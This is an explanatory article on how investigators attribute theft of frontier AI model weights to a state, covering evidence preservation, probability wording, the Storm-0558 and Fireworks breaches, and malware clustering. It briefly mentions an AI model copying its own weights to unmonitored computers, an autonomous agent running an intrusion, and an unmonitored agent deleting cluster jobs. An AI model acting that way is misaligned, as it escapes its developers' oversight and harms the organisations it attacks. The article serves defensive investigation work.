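# Attributing the theft of frontier AI model weights to a state

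## What attribution of a weight theft means

In computer security, attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion or theft and who is responsible for it. Investigators have long done this for stolen files and money. The weights of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, are a newer target, and both AI companies and governments expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal them. A government that names another state as the thief may then impose sanctions or bring criminal charges, so it matters how investigators reached their conclusion and how confident they are in it.

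### Weights, and why a state would take them

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. They are stored in files that total terabytes for the largest models, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. In its study of how to secure weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but many employees know it and it may be possible to infer it from the weights.

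A state has little financial reason to steal model weights. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a government selling public access to a stolen model would lose a price war with the developer because it lacks the chips and scale. A state would also learn little from the weights about how the developer trained the model. It has stronger reasons to strip out the safety training and use the model for surveillance or weapons work, or to speed up its own AI research with a model that the developer uses internally and has not released. Banerjee doubts that the weights are worth much if freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only a couple of months. This doubt has less force for an unreleased model, since outsiders cannot tell how far ahead it is.

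A state with such plans would want to keep them secret because, as Banerjee notes, exposure would harm it diplomatically. The stolen copy may therefore never turn up where investigators can examine it.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. The distiller sends the model many questions through the ordinary customer interface (the API) and trains a different model on the answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and yields a real improvement on high-risk skills, according to the summary in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The evidence of distillation is in customer accounts and their questions, whereas a weight theft leaves traces of exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation's systems. RAND lists distillation among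 the ways to attack weights because its study also covers mimicry, but for attribution the two are best kept separate. The distillation charges that US agencies have brought against Chinese companies are not charges of weight theft. Anthropic expects that as developers close off distillation, stealing the weights will look more attractive by comparison.

Unauthorised use of a model is also different from theft of its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in April 2026 to get an API key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors used the company's copy of the models and did not take a copy themselves.

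### Four questions in one

Attributing a weight theft involves four questions: which machines carried out the theft, which people operated them, which organisation those people worked for, and which government, if any, was behind the organisation. Investigators can answer one of these confidently and still not know the answer to the next.

Suppose an American developer discovers that someone took the weights of an unreleased model, three terabytes of data, from its network over nine nights in March. Its logs show the data going to a rented server in the Netherlands. Dutch police copy the server's disk and find that somebody controlled it through a home router in Penang, which belongs to a dentist who knows nothing about the theft. Investigators have now identified the machines involved but learned almost nothing about the people responsible, because the intruder hijacked the router so that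 the trail would end there.

Some months later, investigators find that the account that paid for the server also bought a pair of running shoes, and the delivery address leads them to a programmer in a third country. Messages on the disk show that this programmer was at the keyboard on six of the nine nights. This identifies at least one of the people involved. But the programmer has a day job at a small security company and also breaks into networks privately for cash, so it is still unclear whether the company knew about the theft.

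An allied intelligence service then obtains the company's internal chat, in which a manager assigns the job and complains about the price of the server. This shows that the company carried out the theft, but not whether the government commissioned it. The company's two largest customers are its country's intelligence ministry and a private AI laboratory, and either would want the model. The company has also been known to steal first and look for a buyer afterwards. The government's role remains unknown until someone finds an order or an advance payment. Even proof that the ministry now holds the weights would not be enough, since the ministry might have bought them after the theft.

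Investigators may also learn the answers in a different order. If a source inside the ministry reports that the weights have arrived before the developer notices the theft, investigators will know which government is involved but not which machine was used. Banerjee also includes the model itself among the potential thieves, since it could copy itself to computers that its developer does not monitor. In that case, investigators would be wrong to assume that a human stole the weights.

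### Probability and confidence

Investigators can seldom answer any of the four questions with a plain yes or no. US intelligence agencies word their judgements according to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a standard for analytic writing that ties each term of likelihood to a range of probabilities.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
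| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level is separate from a probability and rates the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. Agencies use three levels. High confidence means the information is good and usually comes from several sources, though the judgement could still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or the sources are doubtful. ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

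In the invented case, analysts might write that the ministry likely ordered the theft, where "likely" means a probability between 55 and 80 percent. In a separate sentence, they would add that they have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one defector and the ministry's known interest in the model. Low confidence here means that a single new document could greatly raise or lower the probability. If the agency instead had the company's complete order book and found that both customers had asked for this model in the same week, it might judge with high confidence that there was a roughly even chance the ministry ordered the theft. Readers who take "high confidence" to mean "probably true" will misunderstand both judgements.

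Doubts also add up along the chain from machine to government. Say that investigators are 96 percent sure of the machines. Given the machines, they are 90 percent sure of the programmer; given the programmer, 85 percent sure that the company assigned the work; and given that, 70 percent sure that the ministry commissioned it. The probability that the whole account is right is

0.96 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.70 ≈ 0.51.

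Each link is at least likely, but the chance that the full story is true is about even. The ministry could be somewhat more likely than that to be guilty, because it might have acted through another programmer or company. An intercepted order from the ministry would directly raise the probability of its guilt, even if the evidence about the router in Penang were weak.

### Who takes part, and what each can see

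The developer's evidence comes from its own network. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls around its weights, including limits on how fast data can leave, a rule that a second employee must approve access, and central logging with automatic alerts for odd patterns. These controls are meant to stop or catch a thief, but they also record who asked for what and when. The records end at the edge of the network, with the address the data was sent to, and they cover only what the developer chose to log. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report describes an unmonitored AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

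Many models run on computers rented from cloud providers, which hold account, payment and traffic records that a customer's own logs lack. If the thief rented from the same provider as the developer, that provider may be able to see both ends of the transfer, but contracts and privacy law restrict what it can hand over without being asked. Investigators hired by the developer have files on other victims, so they can recognise a server or a piece of malware from an earlier break-in, but they cannot force anyone to talk to them.

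Police can get court orders for records, seize equipment and question suspects, but abroad they depend on foreign colleagues, as with the Dutch disk. Intelligence agencies are usually best placed to identify the organisation and the government behind a theft, because they intercept communications and recruit sources inside foreign ministries. However, they often cannot show what they know without revealing how they learned it. Allied services can add information from their own sources and from data that passes through servers on their territory.

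The evidence starts out in pieces, and somebody has to bring it together. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions that the company passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners, where appropriate, in cases where people had misused its models. Developers are also bringing some of the expertise in-house. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

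### RAND's levels of attacker and of security

How capable an attacker was is a different question from who the attacker was, although people often argue from one to the other. RAND, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, sorts operations into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5:

- OC1 covers amateur attempts: roughly one capable person, a few days and up to $1,000.
- OC2 covers professional opportunists, with weeks to spend and up to $10,000.
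- OC3 covers crime syndicates and insiders, people with legitimate access who take the weights or help someone else take them. The budget runs up to $1 million.
- OC4 covers the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, with about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million.
- OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states: a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

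Each category from OC1 to OC5 includes the abilities of those below it and has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 should withstand an OC3 operation but should not count on withstanding an OC4 operation.

The categories describe operations, and RAND warns that their titles are only examples of who might fall under them. A state can run a low-budget operation. If a stolen password is enough to get in, a state has no reason to risk exposing its best tools, and investigators then find evidence that looks like the work of a criminal. Advanced methods are a better basis for inference. Of the 38 methods of attack that RAND assessed, eight are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5, so traces of one of those would be real evidence of a state or something close to it.

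The claim that only a state could have carried out a theft has become harder to support since 2024. Anthropic's September report, on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, finds that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate well-resourced state operations from individuals. The report is one company's view of the misuse it caught.

### The record so far

As of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights, and no confirmation appears to have followed by 5 December 2026. RAND counted at least one permanent leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Both leaks began with copies the companies had shared with outsiders. According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker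 who broke into OpenAI in 2023 reportedly got into its internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, which is different from taking model weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a victim may not detect a theft or may not disclose it. Most long-running intrusions by capable groups last for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

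On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, which is enough to keep out crime syndicates but not a capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither fully reaches SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

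The objection is reasonable against a precise grade, since an outsider cannot test controls it has never seen. It is much weaker against the main finding, which Anthropic had already conceded. Its February report says its protections are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable means, or sophisticated insiders. According to the August report, no frontier developer can yet stop attackers of this calibre. Whether the two companies are at SL3 or slightly below it therefore matters little for a theft by a state. An intruder who can get past the defences may well be able to reach the logs too, so the developer might have to begin its inquiry with records the thief could have altered.

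## The first days: confirming the theft and preserving evidence

The developer first has to find out whether weights left its systems and, if so, which version. The first hint may come from an alarm, a customer, an intelligence agency or a copy that turns up elsewhere, and it seldom proves a theft. An alarm may show only that somebody opened the files, and a large transfer out of the network may be a misconfigured backup.

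Investigators look for a record of a particular account reading the weight files and a matching record of an outgoing data flow of roughly the right size at the same time or later. A piece of the stolen copy is even stronger evidence. If police seize the rented server before the thief wipes it, the developer can compute a hash of each file on it, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the hashes of its own files. A match shows that the copy is genuine and identifies the version. If the thief has altered the copy, the hashes will differ and investigators will have to compare the models themselves.

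Developers save many versions of a model during training, so identifying the stolen version can narrow down when and where it was copied. Suppose the server in the invented case holds a version that existed only on one cluster, from 2 to 6 March, and was never backed up. Somebody must have copied it from that cluster between those dates, even if the copy left the network later, and investigators need to examine only the accounts that could reach the cluster.

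### Freezing logs and machines

Most systems delete their logs automatically after a set period, so the developer should switch the deletion off at once. Investigators then copy the logs to storage that the intruder cannot reach. They copy the memory of affected machines before anyone turns them off, because memory is lost when the power goes off. Then they copy the disks. They hash each copy and record who has handled it, so that a court can check that nobody changed it. Rented machines are urgent because the provider may wipe them and rent them to the next customer.

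Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the thief. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, describes one such case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). After a break-in at Microsoft's email service, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to choose between disabling the compromised systems and leaving them running to learn more about the intruder. With stolen weights, the right choice depends on whether the transfer is still under way. A developer that catches it halfway should cut it off, since half a model is worth far less than a whole one. Once the thief has the full copy, the developer has less to lose by watching for a while.

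### Which logs to search

The size of the files and the speed of the connection determine how long the transfer took, and so what investigators should look for. For three terabytes:

3,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 3,000 seconds = 50 minutes

3,000,000 MB ÷ 10 MB per second = 300,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 days

At the higher speed, the theft would show up as one enormous spike in minute-by-minute traffic records, and investigators would then check who was reading the weight files during that hour. At the lower speed, about 864 gigabytes would leave each day, and investigators would add up the traffic to each destination over several days. In the invented case, an intruder working eight hours a night for nine nights would have sent nearly 12 megabytes per second. These figures assume a full-size copy, and a thief who compressed the weights would have sent less.

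Either transfer is short compared with the time for which companies keep logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board mentions a standard period of 30 days in the Microsoft case. With 30-day logs, a developer has about 26 days after a three-and-a-half-day transfer ends before the earliest records of it start to disappear. The delay before anyone notices the theft therefore matters much more than the speed of the transfer. If capable intruders usually go unnoticed for years, as RAND found, 30 days of logs will usually cover only the last part of the intrusion. A developer would do better to keep a compact record for years, showing which account read the weights and how much data went where, than to keep every detail for a month.

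### Finding every copy

Copies of a frontier model may be stored on training clusters, in backups, on the cloud machines that serve customers, and with outside testers or partners, as in the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. For each copy, investigators need to know which version it was, who held it and when, and when the holder's logs will expire.

The breaches at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, show how hard suppliers can make it to confirm a theft. Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026 that somebody was using its internal credentials. It said in its first notice that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 9 November, nearly five weeks after the discovery, Fireworks corrected this and said that the breach had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete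 models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). This was not a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

The second breach came through a supplier's supplier. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that on 23 October intruders attacked a cloud provider hosting Fireworks' research machines, and used it to reach those machines a day later. One customer, the software company Notion, heard of an incident on 2 November but learned only on 6 November that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data. A customer that kept logs for 30 days and waited until 6 November to preserve them would already have lost its records of 6 October. A developer that suspects a theft should therefore ask every supplier on the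 first day to preserve its records and to pass the request on to its own hosts.

Fireworks linked the first breach to a criminal group and, according to Claims Journal, gave no information about who was behind the second. Two breaches at the same company within three weeks may have different culprits, so investigators should not assume that evidence about one applies to the other.

### The possible culprits

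Before they favour any explanation, investigators should write down all the plausible ones. For a weight theft, the list has at least these entries:

- An outside intruder, who broke in through a flaw or used a stolen login.
- An insider acting alone. The logs may show only ordinary work by somebody with legitimate access, and no break-in.
- An insider and an outsider together. An employee might hand over a login or switch off an alarm for a foreign service that does the rest. Investigators who find the outsider may stop there and miss the employee.
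- A supplier. Its staff may have taken the weights, or somebody may have broken into its systems. Either way, the developer's own logs may show nothing unusual.
- The model acting on its own, the possibility that Banerjee raises. Lack of ability is no longer a good reason to dismiss this, since Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system drove from start to finish.

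Different kinds of thief can leave nearly the same records. In 2021 a group of hackers captured a login token from a Microsoft engineer's compromised laptop and used it to enter the corporate network as that engineer, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The logs of such a break-in contain the name of an innocent employee. If they contain an AI agent's account instead, the agent may have acted unprompted, or a person may have told it to take the weights. Only the agent's instructions and transcripts can show which happened, and a developer that considers only human thieves may not save them.

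Investigators should use the list of possible culprits to decide which evidence to save. For each one, they should work out which records would confirm it or rule it out, who holds those records and when they will be deleted. They should then collect the records that will be deleted soonest, even if these relate to an explanation that seems unlikely. If they spend two months on their favourite suspect and turn out to be wrong, the evidence about the others may have been deleted.

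### Storm-0558

Microsoft made a list of this kind after the 2023 break-in but still could not establish how its signing key had been stolen. In May and June of that year, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the key, created in 2016, to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. Such a key is used to sign the tokens that let people into their accounts, so its holder can forge a token for somebody else's account. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's email system made it work for company and government accounts too. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion when the US State Department detected it using detailed logs, which the department had paid extra for, and an alert it had written to search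 them.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including that an insider took it when Microsoft created it and that the thieves had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. A team for each hypothesis tried to prove how the theft had happened, that the same method would no longer work, and that Microsoft would now detect an attempt. Nine months later the work was still going on.

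By then Microsoft had already published an explanation. In September 2023, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* reported that a system had crashed in April 2021 and left the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program. Staff had moved the dump to a less protected network, which Storm-0558 later reached through an engineer's account. Microsoft called this the most probable route, although it had no logs of the exfiltration because it had not kept them long enough. In March 2024 it added a correction saying that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft still thinks that the key got out through an operational error and that the group then reached it through the engineer's account. The Board concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when the group obtained the key.

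Investigators were able to name the group despite the missing logs. Microsoft recognised servers that Storm-0558 was known to use, and within ten days of the State Department's call it had confirmed who was in the mailboxes. The government used legal process to get a copy of a server's disk from an American hosting company, and the disk revealed another compromised account. But this evidence only identifies who used the key in 2023. It is reasonable to infer that the same group stole it, but Storm-0558 could have received the key from other hackers or from an insider. Microsoft found no sign of an insider and considers one unlikely, but it cannot check who had access to the key on the day of the theft because it doesn't know the date. The Board also could not establish whether the thieves took other keys.

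Early guesses also misled other investigators. Microsoft first suspected that the intruders were stealing tokens from people's devices, so the NCSC spent the first two days of its inquiry collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. Microsoft told the US Commerce Department that the group had first taken the department's data on 21 June, but logs later showed that the theft had started on 6 June.

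Missing logs would hurt an investigation more after a weight theft than after the theft of a signing key. A stolen key is useful only on its owner's systems, so Storm-0558 left traces each time it used the key. After Microsoft revoked the key, no legitimate system was signing with it, so any further use pointed to the intruders. A thief can run stolen weights on private computers, out of the developer's sight, and the developer can't revoke the weights. If nobody kept records of the theft, investigators may have to wait for a human source or for the stolen model to surface.

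### When the victim decides alone

When a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, the company judged for itself who the attacker was and did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, relies on two people familiar with the incident. They said executives told employees in April 2023 but not the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Nor did the executives think national security was at stake, since they took the intruder for a private person and knew of nothing that connected this person to a foreign government.

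OpenAI's executives may have been right that the hacker had no ties to a government. They knew their own systems better than any outsider, and the public evidence does not contradict them. But they could see little beyond OpenAI's own network, so they could have missed such ties. States also use freelancers, so a government could have been involved even if one person carried out the breach. If OpenAI had told the FBI, the Bureau could have checked its own files for the hacker and asked other companies for records before they were deleted. Many of those records had probably been deleted by the time the press reported the breach in July 2024, more than a year after it happened.

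The company also had an interest in concluding that the hacker acted alone, since a foreign spy would be more embarrassing and call for more expensive defences. Some employees were more worried than the executives that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to its board that the company was doing too little to prevent such theft. None of this shows that the executives reasoned in bad faith, but nobody outside OpenAI could check their judgement.

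A developer also has good reasons to wait before calling the authorities. In 2023, Microsoft held back from contacting the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, because it did not yet know the root cause, and the NCSC's collection of devices shows the harm a premature theory can do. A developer can avoid most of this harm by reporting what it has observed and keeping its theories separate. The channels for such reports are still incomplete. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Trusted systems for sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states.

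### Reporting deadlines

Some legal deadlines run whether or not the victim knows who the thief is.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | A listed company decides that an incident is material | 4 business days | The public |
| California's SB 53 | A developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
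| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | A new state office for AI |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A signatory becomes aware of a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |

The two state laws may not cover a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service. SB 53 counts the exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so it probably has the same gap. The EU code fits much better because it expressly includes the exfiltration of weights, even by the model itself. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. Signatories must report when they have good reason to suspect a breach, and send updates until they resolve it.

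Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so securities rules require it to disclose any material cybersecurity incident, which roughly means one that a reasonable investor would think important. The theft of a leading model would very probably qualify, even if the thief took no customer data. The company has to decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay", according to the guide *Cybersecurity Incidents*, so it cannot wait until it knows the culprit. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* says the filing has to cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. If the company learns a required fact later, it has four business days to amend the filing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). The thief can read these filings too, and may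 wipe servers or drop accounts that investigators have not yet found.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can allow a delay if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A developer that wants the delay has to involve the federal government within days, which OpenAI chose not to do in 2023. A joint petition asks the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. That would give investigators more time to work in secret, but it would also remove a reason for a listed developer to call the authorities early.

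## Evidence from the intrusion: servers, malware and methods

Once the developer has saved its records, analysts search them for anything that the thief also used elsewhere. New servers and software cost money and take time to prepare, so intruders reuse old ones, and each reused item may link the theft to an earlier intrusion that is better understood. These traces, called indicators of compromise, include server addresses, hashes of malicious programs, and combinations of actions that a particular intruder tends to repeat.

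### From one address to a suspect

In the invented case, the analysts start with the address of the rented server in the Netherlands, whose disk the Dutch police have not yet copied. They search security firms' records for domain names that have pointed to the address. They find three from February and March, one of which imitates the login page of the developer's payroll provider. They ignore a fourth from the previous year because it belonged to a bakery, and hosting companies reassign addresses between customers.

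Next they check who registered the three domains. Registrars now hide most customers' names from the public, so without a court order the analysts see little more than the registrar, the registration date and the name servers, which translate a domain into an address. Name servers can still be useful evidence. US prosecutors cited them when they charged five officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) with hacking in 2014 (Rid and Buchanan, *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, 2014). In the same year, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration data to link the online name "cpyy" to a person called Chen Ping. Photographs in Chen's web album then led the researcher to a PLA building in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but security firms disagree about the value of researching individuals, and FireEye and Kaspersky were among the more sceptical.

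The imitation payroll site also had a TLS certificate, which a server uses to set up encrypted connections. Another server can use the same certificate only if it has the matching private key. The analysts search a database of certificates from across the internet and find this one on two more servers, in Singapore and Finland. Whoever ran those servers either set up the Dutch one too or shared the private key with the person who did.

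A configuration file can provide a similar link. In a campaign that Google disrupted in February 2026, the intruders installed software that opened an encrypted tunnel to their own server. Data in the software's configuration file suggested that the intruders had been using the same infrastructure since July 2018, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026).

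One of the developer's hired investigators recognises the Singapore server because malware in a chip designer's network had been controlled from it a year earlier. The analysts compare that malware with a program from the developer's machines and find the same unusual encryption routine. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people have the code. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shared key modules with a later spying program called Duqu. Because the code was not widely available, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both. Shared code can help show who wrote a program, but someone else may have used it.

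Working hours can suggest where the intruders live. The PLA officers' servers checked for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai, and the officers switched the checks off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. This pattern narrows the search to a time zone, which Shanghai shares with Singapore, Manila and Perth. Language can narrow it further. Kaspersky found Spanish computer settings and Spanish slang in malware it called Careto, although the malware's servers were in countries such as Malaysia and Austria.

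The choice of targets is evidence of motive. Rid and Buchanan associate stolen card numbers with criminals, product designs with competing companies, and papers on political or military strategy with intelligence agencies. Model weights would interest almost every suspect, so what else the intruder searched for may be more useful evidence. One espionage program that Kaspersky described in 2014 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". If the thief also looked for the developer's contracts with the defence ministry, a foreign intelligence service becomes more likely than a rival laboratory.

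### Building a cluster

The analysts now have reason to connect the theft with the break-in at the chip designer, but they still cannot name anyone. They record the linked servers, programs and victims as an activity cluster. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, labels such a cluster UNC, for "uncategorized", followed by a number. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) reports that Mandiant had thousands of these clusters in 2019 and only 50 named groups.

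A cluster grows as analysts find more direct links. They often search for these links using Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz's Diamond Model, which describes each event in an intrusion by four features: the adversary, the infrastructure, the capability and the victim. Analysts who know one feature use it to look for the others, and they usually identify the adversary last. In the invented case, they went from a server (infrastructure) to the malware it controlled (capability), and from there to the chip designer (victim).

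Mandiant merges a cluster into an existing group once its analysts can prove the link. Before a cluster can instead "graduate" into a named group of its own, the analysts must understand how the intruders work at each stage of an attack and tie the activity to a state programme or a criminal operation.

Until 2018, Mandiant's experts made all these comparisons by hand. With thousands of clusters they were bound to miss some matches, so the company built a statistical model to suggest them. The model gives rare evidence more weight than common evidence. For malware, the weight of a program is

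share of the cluster's malware records × ln(all clusters ÷ clusters with that program).

Suppose there are 1,000 clusters, of which 800 used a common password-stealing tool and five used a rare backdoor, a program that lets an intruder back in. If the tool accounts for eight of the theft's ten malware records and the backdoor for two, then

common tool: 0.8 × ln(1,000 ÷ 800) ≈ 0.18

rare backdoor: 0.2 × ln(1,000 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.06

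The tool appears four times as often in the records as the backdoor but has about a sixth of its weight. The model then treats each cluster's weights as an arrow and scores a pair of clusters by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if the clusters have nothing in common. An older cluster with one record of the backdoor for every nine of the tool would score 0.98 against the theft. A cluster with the tool in eight of every ten records and a different, equally rare backdoor in the other two would score 0.03. The method ignores the length of the arrows, so a small new cluster can match a group with years of records.

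The model scores malware, infrastructure, methods and other topics separately, then combines the scores. Mandiant's analysts felt that malware should count for more than, for example, a server's location, but they could not agree on objective weights and had too few past decisions to learn from. So they created thousands of artificial clusters by drawing random samples from well-documented groups, and fitted the weights that best predicted whether two samples came from the same group.

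This test is easier than the real task because two samples from a famous group come from records that analysts have already sorted, and any sorting errors are treated as correct answers. Berninger also concedes that the model used the date when analysts recorded an activity because it did not yet fully include the date when the activity happened. The model is better suited to suggesting matches than to deciding them, and Mandiant uses it to suggest them.

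### Merging two clusters

Wrongly merging two clusters can do lasting damage, because analysts will then apply everything they know about one group to the other. The label "Winnti" became almost meaningless after different organisations used it for loosely connected activity, as Collier and Ronis (2023) describe in *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution*. Waiting too long also harms defenders, who need the information while the intruders are still active. A numbered cluster lets analysts publish their findings early. Mandiant published details of the intruders behind the 2020 SolarWinds compromise under the label UNC2452, and merged the cluster with APT29, a Russian group, many months later.

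Attribution took much longer for the intruders who used the encrypted tunnel. Google had tracked them since 2017 as UNC2814, and by February 2026 had confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries. It still called them only a "suspected" Chinese group, and said it had seen no overlap with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that also spies on telephone companies. In July it renamed them DARK CASTLE, in which "CASTLE" stands for China, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026).

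Analysts can also publish a link they have not proved. According to Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution*, Google marks a cluster "Suspected" if it has moderate or high confidence that the cluster belongs to a group, and "Possible Association" if its confidence is low. Before judging a link, Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, gives each kind of evidence default scores for reliability and credibility, so that an analyst who wants to change a score has to think about why.

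Other firms' names for a group are less useful than they seem. Each vendor has its own methods of attribution and its own catalogue of groups (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025). Google warns that two organisations' groups rarely match exactly, because no two see the same intrusions. Two firms may therefore agree about who stole the weights even if they blame differently named groups. If they give the same name, investigators should check whether both relied on the same server.

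Collier and Ronis argue that analysts must link the technical evidence before they can identify a sponsor. This is true for most security firms, which have little else to work with, but an intelligence agency with a source inside a ministry can identify the sponsor first. Rid and Buchanan therefore describe attribution as a process that can run in either direction.

### What each kind of evidence costs to fake

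Analysts who find a match need to know how easily somebody could have faked it. If they find none, they should ask how easily the intruder could have changed servers or tools. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | To change it, an intruder has to | To fake another group's, an intruder has to |
|---|---|---|
| Server addresses | Rent or hijack another machine | Use the same hosting company or relay network |
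| Working hours and language settings | Change a schedule or a setting | Do the same, and keep it up without a slip |
| Domains and server set-up | Register new domains and drop old habits | Copy the details that are publicly visible |
| Private malware | Write or buy a replacement | Capture a working copy or get the source code |
| Private keys and accounts | Create new ones | Steal them |
| Targets over several years | Give up information that the sponsor wants | Spy on somebody else's targets for years |

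Rid and Buchanan say that working hours are easy to fake and language relatively easy to fake, though they think both are worth studying. The private certificate key in the invented case is much stronger evidence of a link, because a rival could not copy it from the public certificate. But its owner could have replaced it in minutes. If the Dutch server had used a new key, the analysts would have learned nothing about who ran it.

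Malware is harder to rank as evidence because its value depends on whether the intruder had only a working copy or also the source code. Anyone attacked with a program may have a working copy and can reuse it, perhaps as a false flag. To build a new version with different functions, an intruder normally needs the source code. Symantec's researchers concluded that Duqu's creators had Stuxnet's source code.

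An intruder's mistakes are hard to place in the table. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that had appeared years earlier in a post with an email address containing his real name. A rival could stage such a slip today but could not easily plant a post from years ago. The running shoes in the invented case are good evidence for the same reason, if the shop's records predate the theft.

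### Relay networks and shared suppliers

The NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), issued jointly with agencies from nine other countries, describes a change in how most intruders linked to China have worked over the past few years. Instead of buying their own servers one by one, they send their traffic through large networks of hijacked devices that somebody else runs. Most of the devices are routers in homes and small offices. The intruder connects to an entry point, often a rented server, and the network passes the traffic through several devices to an exit, usually in the same region as the victim. If someone stole weights from a Californian developer, the IP address in the developer's logs might therefore belong to a family in Oakland.

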